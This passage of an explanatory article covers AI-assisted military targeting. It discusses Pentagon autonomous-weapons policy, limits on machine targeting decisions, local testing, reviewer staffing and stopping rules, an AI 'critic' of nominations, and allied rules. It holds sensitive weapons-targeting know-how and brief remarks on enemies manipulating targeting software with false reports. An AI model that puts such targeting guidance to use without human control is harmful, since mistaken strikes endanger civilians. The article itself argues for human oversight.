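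It is unclear whether the directive covers software like Maven. The directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems, but its definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes functions such as cueing and prioritising targets. The answer may depend on whether the department's lawyers treat Maven as part of a weapon. CSIS wants the next version to cover such software explicitly. Outsiders can't easily check how the department applies the current version, because it has disclosed little about its reviews of specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

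The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the update to be completed by 3 September, with annual reviews after that. By early December there was no public sign of it, though a new version may exist. The secretary must by law tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, so they may hear of it before the public does.

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new edition of its joint targeting doctrine without announcing it. The new edition foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine also says that future wars may require completely autonomous systems, and it calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official responded that the department's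 AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, but that response describes current practice, and the relevant chapter is about the future.

Congress may add its own rules. A Senate committee approved some in 2026, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. But the full Senate had not taken up the annual defence bill by mid-November, and the bill expires on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes a final version first, according to *Defense Readout* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

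The directive specifies who must approve a weapon, but not how long an officer should spend on each target nomination when there are hundreds in a day.

### Dividing the task and limiting it

A planner should first split the mission into its separate decisions. To strike a launcher in a warehouse, for example, the force must notice a vehicle, identify it, choose a weapon, decide whether the expected civilian deaths are acceptable and order the strike. For each decision, the planner applies the two conditions in Goldfarb and Lindsay's classification by asking whether the force has plenty of data from similar places and whether anyone could write down the right answer in advance. Software can be used to notice vehicles even if it makes many mistakes, provided that a person checks what it marks. It should not decide whether the deaths are acceptable, because that depends on what destroying the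 launcher is worth that day.

Any decision given to a machine needs limits that people set beforehand and that the software cannot change. These usually cover the types of target, the area, the duration, the number of attacks and the minimum confidence. Area and duration can greatly affect the risk to civilians. If drones patrol 20 square kilometres of a valley for two hours, and one civilian vehicle an hour passes through every two square kilometres, the drones will examine 20 civilian vehicles. If they mistake 1 percent of such vehicles for military ones, there is an 18 percent chance that they will attack at least one. With the same software, a patrol of five square kilometres for half an hour will examine about one civilian vehicle, and the chance falls to about 1 percent.

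A cap on the number of attacks limits the harm if the false-alarm rate is much higher than the tests suggested. For example, drones allowed to strike only twice before a person checks the results can't destroy a whole convoy of refugees mistaken for a military one.

Planners must base the minimum confidence score on measured results rather than the software's own estimate of its accuracy. The Air Force program that reported 90 percent success was right about a quarter of the time. If a commander wants nine out of ten identifications to be correct, testers must find the score that achieves that rate in the actual theatre, which might be 0.97. If no score does, the software should not nominate that type of target.

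Casualty thresholds need a named owner, a written reason and an expiry date. Otherwise a figure a commander chose for the first night of a war may still apply in the third month, after the danger that justified it has passed.

### Fresh data and local tests

Target information goes out of date at different speeds, so a single age limit makes little sense. If 2 percent of the buildings on a target list change their use each year, a correct record is 99 percent likely to still be right after six months, 90 percent after about five years, and 82 percent after ten. Half of mobile launchers leave within 30 minutes, so the chance that one is still there falls to 90 percent in about four and a half minutes.

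A planner can also start with the certainty she needs and work out how old the data may be. The 2 percent figure is invented, but a force could measure the real one by rechecking a random sample of old records. Even at 99 percent certainty, a list of 1,000 buildings would contain about ten mistakes, so somebody should also look at each building shortly before the strike.

The person who checks a nomination should not belong to the team that produced it, and should use a source that the team did not rely on. If the nomination rests on phone records, the check might use drone video or a report from someone nearby. Ordinary code can block any nomination whose newest image is too old. Staff also need a way to send corrections to the main targeting database, which the 2019 note about the school in Minab never reached.

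Test results from one place may not hold in another. The Department of Defense requires tests in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt, but a more recent memorandum on counter-drone weapons tells officials to treat delay as an operational risk and reuse relevant test data. Officials are to repeat a safety review of the same system and use only if a material change creates a new risk, and legal reviews should generally take no more than ten days, according to The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a copy of the department's press release.

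Reusing test results is sensible for a jammer that will guard several similar bases, but for software that recognises vehicles, the first snowfall can be a material change even if the code stays the same. Planners should therefore list in advance which changes will require a new test, including changes in season, terrain and enemy camouflage.

A force can test targeting software in the theatre without using it to attack anyone. For a few weeks, the software nominates targets without showing them to the staff, who work as before, and a separate team compares both sets of nominations with what later turned out to be true. If the software makes no mistakes in n independent cases, the usual statistical rule is that its true error rate is probably below 3/n. Thirty perfect identifications show only that the rate is probably below 10 percent, and it takes 300 to show that it is probably below 1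 percent. Three hundred pictures of the same ten lorries would not count as 300 cases, because they are not independent.

The Pentagon also wants evidence from the field. Defense Secretary Hegseth set up Project Agincourt in September 2026 to speed up the adoption of autonomous systems. In a letter of 19 October, its leaders promised to use results from exercises and combat to decide which systems to expand and which to cut, and said that no system would "be declared ready on paper" (MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*). They also want commanders in Europe and the Pacific to be able to choose different systems. Both ideas favour local testing. But testing a system in combat could kill civilians before anyone discovers that it mistakes them for soldiers, and the mistake may be hard to detect because a unit can count its hits much more easily than it can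 find out who died.

Monitoring after deployment is a known weakness. The US Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Six had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample was small and some of the projects were at an early stage, but before a system is used in war, planners should know whether anyone will continuously monitor it.

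### Training, logs and a rule for stopping

Reviewers can fail by accepting bad advice or by rejecting good advice, and the West Point cadets seem to have done both. Officers will learn to distrust the machine if a course shows only its mistakes, and to approve everything if it shows only its successes. Trainees need a mix of good and bad nominations whose correct answers the instructors know, and separate scores for how often they reject each kind. An officer who rejects 80 percent of the bad nominations and 5 percent of the good ones is doing useful work, but one who rejects 30 percent of both is doing no better than rejecting nominations at random.

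Officers should continue to practice catching false nominations after the course. Airport security services insert fictional weapons into X-ray images to keep their screeners alert, and a force could similarly plant false nominations among real ones, provided the system makes it impossible to send a planted one to a weapon. If an officer catches half of 40 planted nominations, the officer's true catch rate could be anywhere from about 35 to 65 percent, so a commander should not judge an officer on one bad week.

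The directive already requires the armed services to certify that operators are trained to exercise appropriate judgment. The White House memorandum also ordered an AI curriculum for national security staff within 120 days. The curriculum must cover the limits of AI as well as its capabilities. The Pentagon may lack the people to teach it. Its Responsible AI division had permission to hire ten people in 2023 but had filled only three of those posts by February 2026, and KJZZ reports that it is unlikely to fill the rest.

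The log should let investigators distinguish software errors from poor review and loose limits. For a system in use, it should also show which limits applied at the time, who changed them and how long each nomination waited for a reviewer. The same officer should not both run the system and decide whether its record is good enough.

Planners should also decide in advance what result will stop the system, because after a mistake there will always be a reason to continue. The directive's definition of failure refers to reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" but gives no figure, so planners have to choose one. Suppose a force accepts 2 percent mistaken targets and investigates 50 strikes a week. It could stop using the system whenever it finds four or more mistakes in a week. If the true rate is 2 percent, chance alone will stop the system in about 2 percent of weeks. If the rate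 has risen to 10 percent, the rule will stop the system in about three weeks out of four.

Some events, such as an attack on a hospital or outside the permitted area, should stop the system at once, whatever the weekly count. The career of the officer who can order the stop should not depend on the number of targets struck. The force also needs enough people who can do the work by hand. Otherwise, stopping the system means stopping the campaign, which commanders will be reluctant to do.

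### How many reviewers a tempo needs

Once a planner knows how long a proper review takes, she can work out how many people the planned tempo requires:

reviewers needed = nominations per hour × minutes per review ÷ 60

If 40 nominations arrive each hour and each takes 15 minutes to review, ten reviewers have to work without pause. If each reviewer can concentrate for only 45 minutes in an hour, the force needs 14 on duty, or 42 to fill three shifts a day, before allowing for days off.

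Even ten tireless reviewers would not be enough, because nominations arrive unevenly and some reviews take longer than others. Reviewers cannot save idle time from a quiet period for a busy one, so with exactly ten the queue tends to keep growing. Under a standard queueing formula that assumes random arrivals and varied review times, the average wait is about ten minutes with eleven reviewers and about three with twelve. The wait matters when the target may drive away, so a force that wants to strike quickly needs spare reviewers.

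Planners more often know how many reviewers they have than how many they need. Six reviewers who take 15 minutes per nomination can handle 24 an hour. If the software produces 40 an hour, 128 will be waiting after eight hours. The commander can raise the minimum confidence required for a nomination, leave out less important types of target, bring in more staff, or cut each review to eight minutes. The shorter review would let the six reviewers handle 45 nominations an hour and work through the backlog, but each target would get seven fewer minutes of checking.

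Shortening or skipping the review of targets may sometimes be right, but the commander should make that decision openly. She could order that from 14:00 a certain class of target will get a shorter review, or none, and state why. The legal adviser can then object, and an investigator will later know that officers did not neglect their work. In many forces, it is more likely that nobody gives such an order and tired reviewers shorten the checks on their own.

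### Three missions

The settings below are examples, not official rules, for three cases: a warship under missile attack, artillery that fires back at enemy guns in open country, and a strike on one man in a city.

| | Warship | Enemy guns | One man in a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the machine may attack | Fast objects approaching the ship | Guns at a firing point that radar has located | Nothing by itself |
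| Area and duration | Chosen sectors, while the threat lasts | Five square kilometres for 20 minutes | One address for two hours |
| Oldest acceptable location data | A few seconds | One minute | Five minutes |
| Human review of each attack | None | One minute near houses | Six hours of staff work |
| What stops use | An attack on anything not approaching the ship | A strike outside the area | One mistaken identity |

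On the warship, the captain exercises human judgment in deciding when to switch the gun to automatic and, equally, when to switch it off again. The captain has to exclude sectors that airliners cross, load flight schedules and identification codes, and judge whether an attack is likely enough to justify the risk. An officer with a stop button can help when a track looks strange, but perhaps not when a missile is 20 seconds away. The gun does not need the Pentagon's senior review because it defends a crewed ship and fires at objects rather than people. That exemption would not apply if a captain used similar software to hunt boats near an enemy harbour.

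For attacks on enemy guns, much depends on whether an officer has selected a particular group of targets or only a type of target. The Department of Defense and the UN draft draw this line in the same place. Radar can locate a battery by tracking its shells in flight and calculating where they came from. If an officer then fires guided shells at that battery, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous. If she instead sends drones to look for any howitzer of a certain model, the drones are autonomous weapons and need the senior review, even if they would destroy the same guns.

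Checking 60 firing points an hour, at one minute each, takes only one reviewer by the formula, or two in practice. If half of the gun crews leave within five minutes, waiting one more minute loses about 13 percent of the hits. A commander could accept that loss near farms and drop the check in an empty area that her staff surveyed that morning. People exercise most of their judgment when they survey the area, set the boundaries and choose the 20-minute expiry. Any firing point within, say, 500 metres of a house should go back to a person, because enemies who learn the rule may move their guns next to a house.

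In the city, software can search records, compare video and estimate how many people are in the building. People have to decide whether he is the right man, whether the strike would be lawful, whether killing him is worth the possible harm to any ceasefire talks, and whether to wait until his family has left. If the operator can divert the weapon in flight, people have to keep reviewing the decision to strike until impact.

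If all this takes six hours of staff work per case, ten reviewers on duty day and night can complete 40 cases a day. They would need two and a half years to review the 37,000 men whom Lavender had reportedly linked to armed groups. A force that wants to go faster has to hire more reviewers or spend less time on each man. The directive's senior review may not cover this mission, because the missile is semi-autonomous and the software that suggested the name might not count as part of a weapon. The commander therefore has to supply the checks herself.

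### AI as a critic of nominations

A second program could look for reasons not to strike. It might search recent images, maps and school registers for signs that a building has changed, point out that three reports all come from one informant, or draft the case for waiting until evening. The checks that Palantir added to Maven after Minab do some of this. A program would suit this work well because it can search thousands of records in the minutes a reviewer has, and a false objection usually causes only a delay.

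The critic's effect depends on what reviewers do when it flags nothing. Suppose a reviewer working alone would catch 50 of 100 mistaken nominations. The critic flags 60 of the 100, and she catches 48 of those. If she examines the other 40 as carefully as before, she catches 20 more, for a total of 68. If she assumes the unflagged nominations are sound and approves all 40, her total is 48, two fewer than without the critic. The new targeting doctrine reportedly warns against relying too heavily on AI results that no person has checked (Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the Bloomberg story), and this warning applies to the critic as much as to the software it checks.

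The critic may also make the same mistakes as the nominating software if both rely on one outdated database or on models from the same supplier. If it raised too many weak objections, officers would learn to ignore it. An enemy who knew how the critic worked could protect a missile depot by posting false reports that it was a clinic.

A force can reduce these risks by giving the critic different data and a different developer, and by allowing it only to flag doubts, never to raise a target's score or release a weapon. The screen should show nothing when the critic flags no problem, since users would read a green tick as permission. Staff should plant known mistakes among the nominations and count how many the critic flags, how many its users catch, and how often it flags valid targets. If reviewers catch fewer mistakes with the critic than without it, the force should switch it off. The force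 should not cut reviewers expecting the critic to replace them.

### Allies with different rules

Coalitions complicate all of these decisions because allies may share a target list but disagree about who must approve the strikes. Britain's "context-appropriate human involvement" may not match the human role envisioned in the new American doctrine, and the UN talks have not produced a common standard to settle such differences.

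When allies have different rules on human approval, the simplest solution is to follow the strictest rule of any country whose forces, bases or intelligence a mission uses. That could slow everyone down, so allies may prefer to divide the work. For example, a country that allows automatic fire could handle a port's air defence while one that requires human approval handles strikes on land. But allies can't always keep their data separate. If an ally shares radar tracks on the condition that a person approves any resulting attack, that condition has to stay attached to the tracks. Once software has merged six sources into a single score, nobody can easily remove the ally's contribution.

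Planners should also include extra checks in the staffing calculation. If an allied lawyer needs ten minutes for half of the nominations in the earlier example, the average review grows from 15 to 20 minutes. The coalition then needs more than 13 reviewers working without pause, instead of ten.

Friendly fire could be even more damaging. In June 2026, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked the Pentagon how the revised directive would prevent autonomous weapons and targeting recommendations from causing it. He warned that an incident could lead a foreign government to restrict American access, basing or overflight, and that an adversary might therefore try to provoke one by manipulating a hastily fielded system. This is plausible, because an enemy who made one allied helicopter look hostile might deprive the United States of an airfield that the enemy could not have closed with missiles. Friendly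 fire can also happen without enemy interference, as it did when an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in 2003.

Planners must therefore include allied vehicles and aircraft in the training data and the local tests, and load their identification codes before the first mission. The host government should also know in advance which weapons on its territory can choose their own targets. If it learns this only after an accident, it may close the base in the middle of the campaign.
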